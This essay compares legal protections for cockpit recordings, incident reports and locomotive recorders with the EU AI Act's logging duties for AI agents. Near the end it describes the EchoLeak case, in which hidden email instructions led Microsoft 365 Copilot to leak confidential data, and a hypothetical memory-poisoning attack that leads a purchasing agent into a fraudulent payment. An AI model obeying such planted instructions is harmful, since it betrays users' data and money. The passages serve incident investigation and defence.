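The two dissenting judges, Suzanne Côté and Russell Brown, agreed with most of this test but thought that the Nova Scotia judge had not applied it. A cockpit recording is almost always relevant and more reliable than a pilot's memory, so a court that considers only relevance and reliability will release nearly every one. They pointed out that the Nova Scotia judge had twice stressed the value of complete information but had not said which questions only the recording could answer. He also said nothing about safety in his reasons. Nobody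 on the Supreme Court had heard the recording, so the dissenters wanted a different judge to decide again. They would also have let the Board discuss the contents with that judge in private, without the other parties.

The dissent was right to ask for clearer reasons. If pilots are to trust the promise that courts release recordings only when necessary, they need to see why a particular release was necessary. The majority answered that Airbus had given the judge a chart of what the pilots could not remember, and that he had accepted that other evidence could fill some of the gaps. That makes his decision defensible, but a list of the remaining gaps would have been a better guide for the next judge.

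### Britain: different answers for different records

British law lets only the High Court, or the Court of Session in Scotland, order accident investigators to release protected records. In 2015 and 2016 these courts dealt with three crashes:

| Crash | Who wanted the records | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Puma helicopter, Shetland, August 2013; four deaths | The Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief prosecutor | Cockpit voice and flight data recording | Nothing he had asked for |
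| Hawker Hunter jet, Shoreham air show, August 2015; 11 deaths | Sussex Police | Film from cameras in the cockpit | The pilot's statements to investigators; results of tests and experiments |
| AW139 helicopter, Norfolk, March 2014; four deaths | The Norfolk coroner | Nothing | Cockpit voice recording and full transcript |

In the Super Puma case, the Lord Advocate wanted an expert to assess how the crew had flown the approach, and the pilots' union opposed him. The judge, Lord Jones, ruled in June 2015 that the public interest in investigating the four deaths outweighed any harm to future safety investigations. No prosecution followed, and a fatal accident inquiry examined the crash in 2020.

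The Shoreham pilot survived, and the police were considering manslaughter charges against him. The High Court refused to give them his statements because doing so would plainly discourage other people from speaking openly to accident investigators. It let them have the film because the cameras had been installed by choice, for private and commercial purposes, and would have recorded the flight whether or not anyone later cooperated with an investigation. It refused them the test results because they could commission their own tests. The pilot stood trial in 2019, and the jury acquitted him.

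In the Norfolk case, decided on the same day in September 2016, the coroner had ordered the investigators to hand over the recording and fined their chief inspector for refusing. The High Court held that coroners had no power to do this. The Lord Chief Justice added that a coroner should not normally reinvestigate matters that expert accident investigators had already covered, unless there was credible evidence that their work was incomplete or flawed. In 2022 the High Court used similar reasoning to refuse the coroner in the Shoreham inquests access to the film, although the police had been able to use it.

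The distinction between statements and recordings makes sense. Releasing recordings is likely to affect cockpit speech less than releasing statements affects what witnesses say, because a pilot who fears the police would have to say less on every flight in case one ends in a crash. But releasing a recording may be more intrusive, because a witness knows that someone is taking a statement, while a pilot may have forgotten the microphone.

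### The case for victims and prosecutors

A Canadian inquiry into aviation safety warned in 1981 that absolute secrecy could deprive an injured passenger of the only evidence of what caused the accident. The Supreme Court of Canada relied on this warning in the Halifax case. The problem is most obvious when the pilots have died, but it also arises when they survive and forget the details that matter, as the Halifax pilots did. Without the recording, a passenger can't find out what the pilots said to each other.

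Secrecy can also give one side an advantage. After the Toronto crash, investigators played the recording to the Air France pilots to refresh their memories. If the court had withheld it, the pilots could still have testified with its help, but NAV Canada's lawyers could not have checked what they said. The Board's published report already contained the substance of many of the conversations, so withholding the recording would have protected the pilots' privacy less than it seemed to.

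The people asking for a recording may be defending themselves in a lawsuit. Passengers were suing NAV Canada and Airbus over crashes, and both companies wanted evidence about the part pilots had played. In the Halifax case, Air Canada and its pilots were also defendants, and opposing release served both their interest in candour and their interest in winning. The passengers complained that the Board's appeals had delayed their case by more than two years.

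How much victims lose without the recording depends partly on how their country compensates them. New Zealand has a public scheme that pays for injuries without proof of fault, and its courts dismissed the Ansett families' claims for ordinary damages because the scheme replaced such claims. According to *DH8A, Ansett, Palmerston North NZ, 1995(Legal Process*, a summary of the case, the families could still seek exemplary damages, which punish a defendant. Canadian passengers who have to prove negligence to recover their losses have a stronger claim to the recording.

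Prosecutors have a different argument, which is strongest when the conduct was extreme. AeroSafety World's *Shaping Safeguards* (2012) describes an airliner that overran a runway in Indonesia in March 2007, killing 21 people. Investigators concluded that the captain had landed at about twice the correct speed after ignoring 15 alarms and the first officer's repeated requests to abandon the landing. Flight data can show the speed, but a voice recording is needed to show what the first officer said. A court sentenced the captain to two years in prison, but a higher court overturned the sentence.

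Even people who argue for protection accept that it has limits. In the same article, Kenneth Quinn, a lawyer for the Flight Safety Foundation, says aviation should not have immunity from criminal law. He would still keep safety information out of court unless a fair trial required it and it was unavailable elsewhere. ICAO's training slides, *Introducing the new Appendix 2 to Annex 13*, list signs of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent among the factors an authority should consider when deciding on release.

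Woerth answered the prosecutors that pilots keep their right against self-incrimination when they enter a cockpit. Unlike a suspect, who can refuse to answer police questions, a pilot cannot refuse to be recorded at work. This is a good reason to restrict the use of recordings more in criminal cases than in lawsuits. In a lawsuit, a judge can confine the recording to the parties and their lawyers, and the losing side usually pays money. A prosecution can end in prison, and it uses a safety device to collect the evidence. The Canadian majority noted that criminal cases might involve different interests, but did not decide how to weigh them.

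A complete ban is too strict. A recording can also clear a pilot, and the 15 ignored alarms in Indonesia were not the kind of honest mistake that the protection is meant to uncover. A judge who listens in private can distinguish honest mistakes from conduct like that. The New Zealand police got their recording under a procedure that did not assign a judge to do this.

### When the public hears about a recording

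A leak bypasses any conditions a court could attach to a recording's release. In August 2008 a Spanair airliner crashed while taking off from Madrid, killing 154 people. The crew had not set the flaps and slats, which give a wing extra lift at low speed. Someone leaked the last cockpit audio to the Spanish media, and it ended up on the internet.

According to ICAO's slides, public curiosity and fascination are not substantive reasons for disclosure. Choi and Truxal (2024) go further in *Accessibility of investigation records from the aircraft accident at Bijlmermeer*, a comparison of several countries' laws for a Dutch advisory body. They concluded that cockpit recordings must not become public and so are not subject to a balancing test. Courts in Canada and Scotland did weigh the interests, but they were deciding whether to give a recording to particular people for a particular case.

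According to AeroSafety World's article, Spanish authorities dropped negligent homicide charges against two maintenance technicians in the following years, and aviation officials began training judges and talking to the police about safety information. A Spanish judge later refused to give draft accident reports to lawyers in civil cases. These steps may prevent some careless court orders, but they would not stop another leak by someone who already had the audio.

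#### Air India flight 171

Investigators can also cause trouble by publishing a lawful but partial account. On 12 June 2025, Air India flight 171 crashed shortly after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published a preliminary report a month later. According to the report, the two switches that control the fuel supply to the engines had moved to the cut-off position one second apart just after take-off. One pilot had then asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other had replied that he had not.

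The report paraphrased this exchange in two sentences. It did not say which pilot had asked the question, quote their exact words or include the surrounding conversation. The public learned that one of two named men might have cut off the fuel, and that one of them had denied it. Within days the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, in the early view of US officials, the recording suggested the captain had done it. The Indian investigators condemned selective and unverified reporting, and the head of the NTSB called such reports premature.

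The dispute moved to India's Supreme Court, where a safety group asked the judges to order the release of the full flight data and a complete, timestamped transcript. The captain's father, who wanted an independent inquiry led by a retired judge, also went to the court. In November 2025 the judges told him that nobody could blame his son on the basis of the preliminary report.

The movement of the fuel switches was the most important fact the investigators had, and bereaved families had good reason to want to know about it within weeks. The investigators could have reported it from the flight data and left the conversation for the final report, but readers would then not have known that a pilot had denied moving the switches. A fuller transcript would have shown the context, but it would also have exposed more of two dead men's words before anyone had finished analysing the recording. The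 two-sentence paraphrase was probably the worst option, because it drew attention to the pilots without giving readers enough to judge either of them.

### Has anyone measured a change in behaviour?

None of these rulings cites a measured change in how pilots talked or cooperated after a release. The most specific evidence is a sworn statement in the Halifax case, in which a representative of the Canadian Board said investigators had recently seen "a number" of cases where pilots might have erased or overwritten recordings. It was unclear whether any pilot had done so deliberately, and some of the sound may have been lost through the recorders' normal overwriting.

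Pilots' unions made the same prediction in Canada as in New Zealand. The law firm AHBL's article *Court Orders Production of Cockpit Voice Recording* reports their argument that pilots might disable recorders rather than risk disclosure. Once the Ontario courts had released the Air France recording, the Board could have tested its fears by comparing how many pilots refused interviews, or how often recordings were missing, before and after 2010. When the Board reached the Supreme Court 12 years later, the majority described no such comparison in its account of the evidence on candour.

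The courts differed in the proof they required. Ontario's judges dismissed the Board's warning because no evidence supported it, while the English judges in the Shoreham case accepted that releasing a pilot's statements would discourage other witnesses. The cases involved different kinds of records, and the prediction is more plausible for witness statements.

The lack of a measured effect is only weak evidence that release does no harm. Courts have released few recordings, usually to a small group of people, so even a careful study might have missed a small effect. The Spanair leak would have been a better test because it exposed pilots' voices to anyone online. AeroSafety World's account of the aftermath covers judges, prosecutors and police, but not whether Spanish pilots spoke differently afterwards.

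## Recordings and reports used in everyday safety work

Airlines and railways have too few accidents to learn enough from accidents alone. A steep descent or a misheard instruction usually ends in a normal landing, and no accident investigator hears of it. So airlines analyse data from ordinary flights, pilots report their own mistakes, and Canadian railways review samples of recordings from locomotive cabs. The protections in Annex 13 cover accident and incident investigations, so this everyday work needs its own rules.

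| Arrangement | Record | Who can link it to a person | Main limit on its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data monitoring (United States) | Aircraft measurements | A few people at the airline, usually including a pilots' representative | The regulator may not use it to penalise the airline or crew, except for criminal or deliberate acts |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (United States) | Written accounts by pilots and others | NASA analysts, until they remove the names | The regulator may not use the report in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes |
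| Locomotive recorders (Canada) | Sound and video of the crew | Staff chosen by the railway; for random checks, not the crew's direct managers | No discipline, except for tampering and seven listed threats to safety |

### Flight data monitoring

In flight data monitoring, an airline routinely collects digital data from its aircraft and searches it for unusual events, such as a fast descent close to the ground. American airlines call this Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). The FAA began a trial in 1995. Airlines and pilots' associations supported the trial but said they would stop taking part unless the agency wrote protection from enforcement into its regulations.

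The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars the agency from using data from an airline programme it has approved in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The agency had proposed a further exception for enforcement meant to correct a problem, but dropped it from the final rule.

Only the airline has the data from individual flights. The FAA receives statistics that combine many flights, such as the average peak rate of descent below 2,000 feet for each type of aircraft at each airport. The airline must also tell the FAA about every corrective action it takes. If the airline ignores a danger that the data reveal, the FAA can withdraw its approval, but data collected before the withdrawal stay protected.

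Someone still has to speak to the crew, because the data rarely explain why the crew acted as they did. At many American airlines, this person is a pilot from the union, called the gatekeeper. Suppose the software flags a steep approach. The airline's analysts see the event but not the crew's names. The gatekeeper looks up the crew, phones them and learns that air traffic control kept them high until late in the approach. The analysts receive that explanation without learning who gave it, and the airline can raise the problem with air traffic control.

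Guidance from the Uganda Civil Aviation Authority describes a similar arrangement. The data remain identifiable at first so that a crew representative, or someone else the airline and crew both trust, can follow up in confidence. The guidance makes an exception if the airline or a crew member believes a pilot poses a continuing, unacceptable risk. The airline can then identify the pilot and act, using a procedure both sides agreed before the event.

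The American rule restrains the FAA but not the employer, so pilots also depend on their agreement with the airline for protection. European law applies to employers directly. According to the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), airlines must monitor flight data on aeroplanes over 27,000 kg, and their programmes must be non-punitive and protect the sources of the data.

### NASA's reporting system

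In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA flight 514 that December. United shared the lesson only within the company. The FAA started a national reporting programme in May 1975, but soon recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from using it, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

It therefore asked NASA, which cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences, to receive the reports. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, NASA also saw a benefit for its own research on human performance. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can submit reports to it.

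NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. NASA stamps it with the date, and two analysts read it within five working days.
2. If the analysts find an urgent hazard, they send a warning without names to an organisation that can deal with it.
3. If they select the report for fuller analysis, they may phone the person who wrote it.
4. NASA removes the name, address and date stamp, and returns the top strip of the form to the writer as proof of filing.
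5. NASA destroys the original. The version without names goes into a public database.

Some reports do not follow this route. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the rules, NASA passed on reports of crimes and accidents with the names still attached. Crime reports went to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports went to the NTSB and the FAA.

NASA keeps the name of each person who files a safety report long enough to ask them questions, then destroys it so that nobody can demand it later. This means a researcher who notices a pattern years afterwards cannot contact the people who wrote the reports.

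#### What the writer gets in return

A federal regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, bars the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, in enforcement. Accidents and crimes are excluded. The FAA may still learn of a violation in another way, for instance from air traffic control. It can then make a formal finding against the pilot, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

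- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years; and
- the pilot can prove that he or she filed a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, who flew himself around California, describes using NASA's reporting system after he briefly entered restricted airspace near a busy airport. A controller had told him to "remain clear", but another transmission drowned out part of the message and he thought he had been cleared to enter. Radar could have shown that he crossed the boundary, but only he could explain what he had heard. He says he reported it because NASA had no enforcement power and no interest in assigning blame.

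#### Who sends the reports

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 request to continue collecting reports, estimated that ASRS and a smaller system for railways would together receive up to 130,000 reports a year.

The same document attributes the flow of information to people reporting directly to NASA instead of to an employer or regulator. But by its own estimate, airlines would forward 107,100 of about 126,000 ASRS reports, or 85%, from their own reporting systems. The employer therefore usually receives the account first, and when NASA destroys its copy, that doesn't affect the airline's copy. NASA's independence probably matters most to private pilots like Accascina, who have no airline programme to report to.

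NASA also has limited capacity to study the reports it receives. According to an old InvestigateWest article, about 10 part-time experts read every report but fully processed only 20%, and the budget had not grown since 1997.

### Locomotive recorders in Canada

Pilots decide what to put in an ASRS report, but train crews can't choose what a locomotive recorder captures, because it runs whenever the engine does. Canada's Transportation Safety Board first asked for voice recorders in locomotives in 2003. In 2012, a passenger train derailed at Burlington, Ontario, killing the three crew members. Investigators could not establish how the three had been working together, so the Board asked for video as well.

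Canadian railways were free to install voice and video recorders in locomotives, but they had little reason to because the law barred them from reviewing the recordings. In 2018 Parliament made the recorders compulsory and gave companies limited access to the recordings. The Canada Gazette's *Locomotive Voice and Video Recorder Regulations* (2020) set out the detailed rules and took effect two years after publication. The cameras must be good enough to show facial expressions, and the crash-protected memory keeps the last 48 hours and erases anything older.

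A company may run a random check once a month. A random number generator picks the day, then at least two but no more than 10% of the locomotives due to run that day, then up to three start times for each locomotive. The company downloads 30 minutes of recording from each start time and normally has to erase the downloads within 30 days. People who schedule or manage employees may not make the selection, and the crew's direct managers may not watch the recordings.

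Every time someone opens or downloads a recording, the system must create an entry that cannot be altered and that carries the person's electronic signature. The company must show these entries to its crews each month. The pump factory's log had no record of who had read it.

#### The bar on discipline and its exceptions

The Government of Canada's *Canadian Transportation Accident Investigation and Safety Board Act* (2022) bars the use of these recordings against crew members in disciplinary, competence or legal proceedings. But under the Railway Safety Act, also published by the Government of Canada, a company that is properly reviewing a recording may use it to address certain threats to safety. The regulations list seven:

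- using a mobile phone when the railway radio is available
- lying or sitting in a sleeping position
- using a personal entertainment device
- reading something unrelated to the job
- consuming alcohol or impairing drugs
- having an unauthorised person in the cab
- failing to say clearly what the operating rules require crew members to tell each other

The company must promptly notify everyone it can identify on the recording. Within 30 days of that notice, it must tell the employee it holds responsible whether it will use the recording, and it must let that employee see the recording on request. It then keeps the recording for at least two years.

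The last threat on the list is silence, so a recorder may make crews more careful to say the required words. It may also discourage optional remarks, as pilots' unions fear it does in the cockpit.

#### Objections from unions and the privacy commissioner

Teamsters Canada (2014), a union that represents train crews, accepted the recorders but wanted access only after accidents. When the government proposed giving companies more access, the union called it constant surveillance and warned that managers could watch crews live (*Teamsters demand explanations from Minister Garneau on Bill C-49*, 2017). The government later said the law did not support live viewing. Another union, Unifor, argued that continual monitoring would increase stress at work. The railway CP opposed a ban on everyday use, comparing it to giving police officers radar guns but not letting them issue speeding tickets, according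 to Canadian Manufacturing's *Privacy battle brewing over use of voice, video recorders* (2016).

Daniel Therrien, the federal privacy commissioner, warned in a 2017 letter quoted on openparliament.ca that broad company access could lead to misuse or "function creep", the gradual spread of data to new purposes. The following January, in *Appearance before the Senate Committee on Transportation and Communications on Bill C-49*, Therrien (2018) considered random safety checks reasonable if the controls were good enough. He still objected that the bill exempted railways from parts of federal privacy law and that the government might add new purposes by regulation.

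Therrien also told the senators that nobody could use the recordings in disciplinary proceedings. The head of the Transportation Safety Board described the bill more accurately to MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca. She said the ban had exceptions for tampering and for threats to safety, and that the regulations had yet to define those threats. Until they did, crews could not know how much protection they had.

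The locomotive's measurements have less protection than its sound and video. The Western Standard reported that a judge of Canada's Federal Court allowed an anonymous requester to receive event recorder data on a 2019 derailment in British Columbia. The event recorder logs speed and braking.

### Cockpit cameras

The NTSB first asked for cameras in airliner cockpits in 2000, a few months after an EgyptAir flight crashed into the Atlantic. American investigators attributed the dive to one of the pilots, while the Egyptian authorities blamed a mechanical fault. The FAA declined to require cameras, and the NTSB asked again in 2015. A camera might have shown who moved the fuel switches in the Air India crash of 2025.

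Pilots' unions reply that images are easy to misread, that more detailed flight data would be a better use of the money, and that footage of a crew's last moments would eventually leak. The Spanair leak makes the last fear reasonable. The risk of misreading is a weaker objection, because investigators can also misread sound and measurements, and images would give them something to check those against.

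IFALPA adds that flight recorders should not become a tool for checking a particular pilot's judgement, performance or ability. Something similar happened on Canada's railways, where Parliament let companies use locomotive recorders for routine checks fifteen years after the safety board first asked for the recorders. A camera that filmed the controls but not the pilots' faces would be less intrusive and could still have settled the question about the fuel switches.

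### Just culture

People who work in aviation safety call the principle behind these rules "just culture". EU Regulation 376/2014 on reporting aviation incidents defines it as a culture in which front-line staff are not punished for acts or decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

Recklessness is hard to classify under the American rules. A pilot who continues a badly flown approach to save time intends to continue but not to crash. The FAA's rule on flight data excludes "deliberate" acts from protection, and its penalty waiver for ASRS covers only "inadvertent" ones. Under both rules, the FAA decides which word fits this pilot, and it is the agency that pilots feared in the first place. It has fewer chances to do this with flight data because it doesn't hold the records of individual flights.

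Canada's list of seven threats leaves less to judgement, and crews can read it in advance. But a list can be both too broad and too narrow. This one includes reading a magazine in a stationary train, unless company policy allows it, but omits deliberate speeding. If a recording showed a crew laughing about breaking the speed limit, the company would have to make its case from the event recorder instead. According to openparliament.ca, an MP asked a witness during the debate on the bill whether even an egregious act that endangered many people could never be used as evidence. That is a fair question, and few people would say it never could.

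Who decides, and when the procedure is agreed, may matter as much as the wording. The training company Sassofia (2023) advises airlines to decide on sanctions for gross negligence under documented procedures that everyone understands. The Ugandan guidance goes further by having both sides agree on the procedure before anything happens, when neither knows which answer would suit it.

### Do people report more, and behave differently?

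NASA's 2025 statement predicts a "significant loss of safety data" if reporters lost their protection, but gives no measurement. It cites 640 public comments that overwhelmingly supported the reporting systems. People who comment on a reporting system are likely to value it already, so the comments show little about everyone else's views.

In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report incidents confidentially and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before the new system to nearly 1,000 in its first year. The increase is far too large to be chance. But the same law made it an offence not to report, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from protecting controllers and how much from requiring them to report.

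Better evidence on whether monitoring changes conduct comes from road transport. *Evaluation of an In-Vehicle Monitoring System* (Bell and colleagues, 2017) studied 315 vehicles at two American companies for about two years. Warning lights that alerted drivers to harsh manoeuvres did not significantly reduce risky driving compared with a control group. When supervisors also watched video with the drivers and coached them, the odds of risky driving fell to about half those in the control group. This kind of coaching requires a supervisor to know who was driving, whereas the gatekeeper in flight data monitoring keeps supervisors from knowing who was flying. An airline can still provide coaching by having a fellow pilot do it. The study did not measure whether drivers became less open with their supervisors.

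Canada's government assumed that locomotive recorders would deter unsafe behaviour, without estimating by how much. It calculated that preventing 4.35% of the relevant accidents and incidents would cover the recorders' C$76.79 million cost, but it had no measurement showing that the recorders would prevent that many.

#### More reports do not mean more safety

ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and 106,087 in 2023. These totals depend on how much people fly, how easily they can report and how many airlines forward their reports, as well as on how often things go wrong. The 39% fall in 2020 and the 62% rise by 2023 therefore don't measure changes in safety. Likewise, the Danish increase shows that controllers reported more incidents, but it doesn't establish whether more incidents occurred.

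A report improves safety only if someone acts on it. After an ASRS alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would repaint and enlarge an "X" on a closed stretch of pavement and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake the area for one in use. A later fall in reports about that spot could mean that the new marking worked or that pilots had stopped reporting the problem. Flight data can help show which, because aircraft record their movements whether or not anyone files a report. The FAA listed this kind of follow-up among the purposes of FOQA.

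## What European law and technical proposals ask agents to record

Canada's locomotive rules specify how sharp the cameras must be and how many hours of recording the memory must hold. The European Union's AI Act also requires logs for some AI systems, but it does not specify most of what those logs must contain. Its logging duties have not taken effect yet, and many agents will never be subject to them.

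The duties cover only what the Act calls high-risk systems. These normally include AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recognising people's faces from a distance, screening job applicants and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. AI can also be high-risk if it works as a safety component in a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device. The pump factory's purchasing agent does neither kind of work, so under the Act the factory could run it without a log. A second agent bought to screen job applicants would normally count as high-risk.

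### The logging duties

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12*, a page of its online edition of the Act, gives the purposes for which those events must be relevant:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or has changed substantially
- helping the developer, which the Act calls the "provider", to monitor the system after selling it
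- helping the deployer to monitor the system in use

Article 12 lists exact fields only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that searches a crowd for wanted faces. The log for such a system must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. Article 12 has no such list for the hiring agent, so its developer has to decide whether the relevant events include each application the agent opened and each score it gave, or only its final recommendation.

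Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. None of these provisions expressly requires a deployer to leave logging switched on. However, deployers must follow the developer's instructions for use, so a developer could require it there.

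The phrase "under its control" can leave a gap. If the hiring agent runs on a model with zero data retention, the model's supplier may have nothing to keep, which would leave the factory's copy as the only one.

### Why the duties start in 2027 and 2028

The logging duties were due to apply from August 2026. Six days before the deadline, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Lawmakers mainly cited delays in preparing the technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that would supervise companies and check their systems.

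A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hiring agent that a private employer bought in November 2027 could therefore run for years without an Article 12 log. However, developers often replace the model inside an agent, and it is unclear whether that would count as a significant design change.

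The delay does not affect lawsuits. As ComplexDiscovery points out, someone may ask what an agent did on a particular afternoon well before December 2027, and a court will not wait until the Act's requirements apply.

### Which authorities can see the logs

Article 21 lets an authority demand access to the logs a developer controls if it gives its reasons. Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with the authorities too. The authority is usually national, but the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. It would be responsible, for example, if OpenAI sold a hiring agent built on one of its own models.

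The amending law gave the AI Office a power, similar to a legal hold, to order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to check whether the company has complied with the Act. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documents through the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for AI products), which can request them from the developer or deployer.

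Information that the AI Office collects with these powers may be used only for the purposes of the Act. This restriction resembles Annex 13's rule on cockpit recordings, but the Act's purposes include punishing companies that break it. The Office can impose fines and must publish its decisions with the companies' names, so the restriction offers little reassurance to an engineer deciding whether to write down a mistake. It also covers only what the Office has collected, so a litigant could still ask the company for the original.

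Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It does not restrict the use of the logs to discipline staff, whereas Canadian law does restrict that use of locomotive recordings. Data protection law and national employment law may limit it, and the AI Act allows member states to protect workers more strongly.

### Six months and data protection law

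The AI Act sets a minimum storage period, while data protection law limits storage. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs a specified purpose for holding personal data, may hold only the data that purpose requires, and must delete or anonymise them when the purpose ends. The GDPR does not set a general limit in days.

Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves these rules in force, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Under Article 26(6), the six-month minimum applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

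They need not conflict for most of a log, because the duty to keep it is reason enough for the first six months. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, an article on the German data protection site datenschutz notizen, calls this minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. After six months, the chance that a log might one day be useful is too vague a reason to keep it, and the company needs a more specific one, such as an open investigation or a system whose faults take longer to appear.

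Deciding what belongs in the log is harder. Suppose an applicant's letter mentions a year of illness, and the hiring agent gives her a low score. If the agent marked her down for the missing year, the sentence about her illness is the best evidence of discrimination, and a log that records only that the agent read the letter would omit it. Nobody can know when the agent reads the letter whether that sentence will be needed as evidence, so a developer that leaves out health information to protect applicants may also remove the proof that the agent treated one of them unfairly.

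A sensible compromise is to store the content separately from the event log. For at least six months, the log would show that the agent opened the letter and what score it gave. The letter would have its own deletion date, based on how long an applicant has to challenge the decision. The developer has to build in this separation from the start, because the six-month minimum presumably also covers the letter once it is part of the automatically generated log. Deployers of high-risk systems can explain their reasons in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. Article 26 requires them to use the developer's information in preparing it.

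### The international logging standard

Technical standards could fill in some of what Article 12 leaves open. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes two of them. ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation for logging, and a European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to connect that work to the Act. Once such European standards are final and officially recognised, a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover.

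The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* covers common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model, a shared way to describe events and their data. It covers AI systems in general and is for use with a risk management system. A company's risk assessment will therefore probably influence which events it logs, so two companies could follow the standard and keep quite different records.

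The final draft went to a ballot, the last vote before publication, on 28 August 2026. The European version will take longer. A catalogue entry for an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists the European version's publication date as 14 June 2027, which would leave companies less than six months before the first logging duties begin.

A common format will not be enough to make logs comparable because, as Wang and colleagues warn, records with the same structure may not have the same meaning. For example, "approved" might mean that a supervisor clicked a button in one company's log, but that a preset rule let the action through without anyone seeing it in another's.

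### Working back from the causes of an incident

Article 12 starts from the purposes of monitoring. Ezell and colleagues start from what can go wrong with an agent and work back to the records that would show it. They sort causes into three kinds, all of which could have contributed to the order for 5,000 valve seals:

- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Training may have rewarded the purchasing agent for finishing orders without asking questions.
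- **Contextual factors** come from the task, the tools and the information available. The buyer wrote "as agreed" instead of giving a number, and the email thread contained two numbers.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The agent took the factory's yearly consumption for the quantity agreed. The term does not imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

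A different repair would suit each kind of cause. The developer could change the training, the factory could require a quantity in every request, or someone could add a check that compares each order with earlier ones.

The paper then matches records to the causes they help identify. Users' requests and outside information help identify contextual factors, and records from the surrounding software help identify system factors. Within the activity log, only reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and metadata help identify all three kinds of cause. Without the reasoning trace, an investigator could see that the agent had ordered too many seals, but would have to guess whether it had overlooked Tomas's remark about 500 or misunderstood it. The trace is imperfect evidence, so an explanation based on it would still be provisional.

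Some useful records are outside the conversation with the model. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the state of a tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. If the supplier's order form already showed 5,000 when the agent opened it, the form may have contributed to the error. To rerun an incident, investigators also need the exact model version, the complete inputs and settings such as the random seed, a number that can make a partly random process repeatable.

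The paper applies this scheme to EchoLeak, a weakness researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential information without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft repaired the weakness, and public advisories explained what could happen, but outsiders could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a real request or had identified it as suspicious and followed it anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning traces and a record of changes to Microsoft's defences. These records are very sensitive, but if nobody examines them, the repair might be incomplete.

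#### What to report and what to keep

Ezell and colleagues therefore propose that the incident report contain a redacted log, or only the harmless parts of the log. The developer would keep the complete log and show it to investigators on request. Accident investigators similarly publish the relevant lines of a cockpit transcript but keep the recording from the public.

Ezell and colleagues propose a default storage period that an investigation could extend, but they do not say how long it should last. The 30 days they give as an example of current practice is much shorter than the Act's six months. An extendable default lets most logs, which record nothing of interest, be deleted early. However, investigators have to hear of a problem before the default period ends, and after the San Francisco near miss they heard too late.

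Under zero data retention there may be nothing to extend. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce misuse. Selecting customers carefully does help with misuse, but it does much less to prevent accidents, since a trustworthy hospital's agent can misread an email as easily as anyone else's.

### Memory, delegation and tools

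In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what investigators need after an attack on an agent. They point out that the AI Act doesn't specify log fields for tool calls, what an agent writes to its memory, or delegation, in which a person or another agent gives the agent a task. They also argue that keeping logs for six months may not be long enough for attacks that build up slowly.

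Six months of logs may not be enough to trace an attack on the purchasing agent. For example, someone posing as a supplier emails the factory in January, and the agent saves a note in its memory that the supplier has a new bank account. In September it pays a real invoice into that account. With six months of logs, investigators can see the payment and the false note, but not the January email that led the agent to save it.

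A good rule would be to keep a record of where each memory came from for as long as the agent keeps the memory, plus a period for investigation. This adds relatively little personal information, because the agent is already storing the memory. Keeping every log for years would also solve the problem, but it would greatly reduce the privacy of everyone whose email the agent reads.

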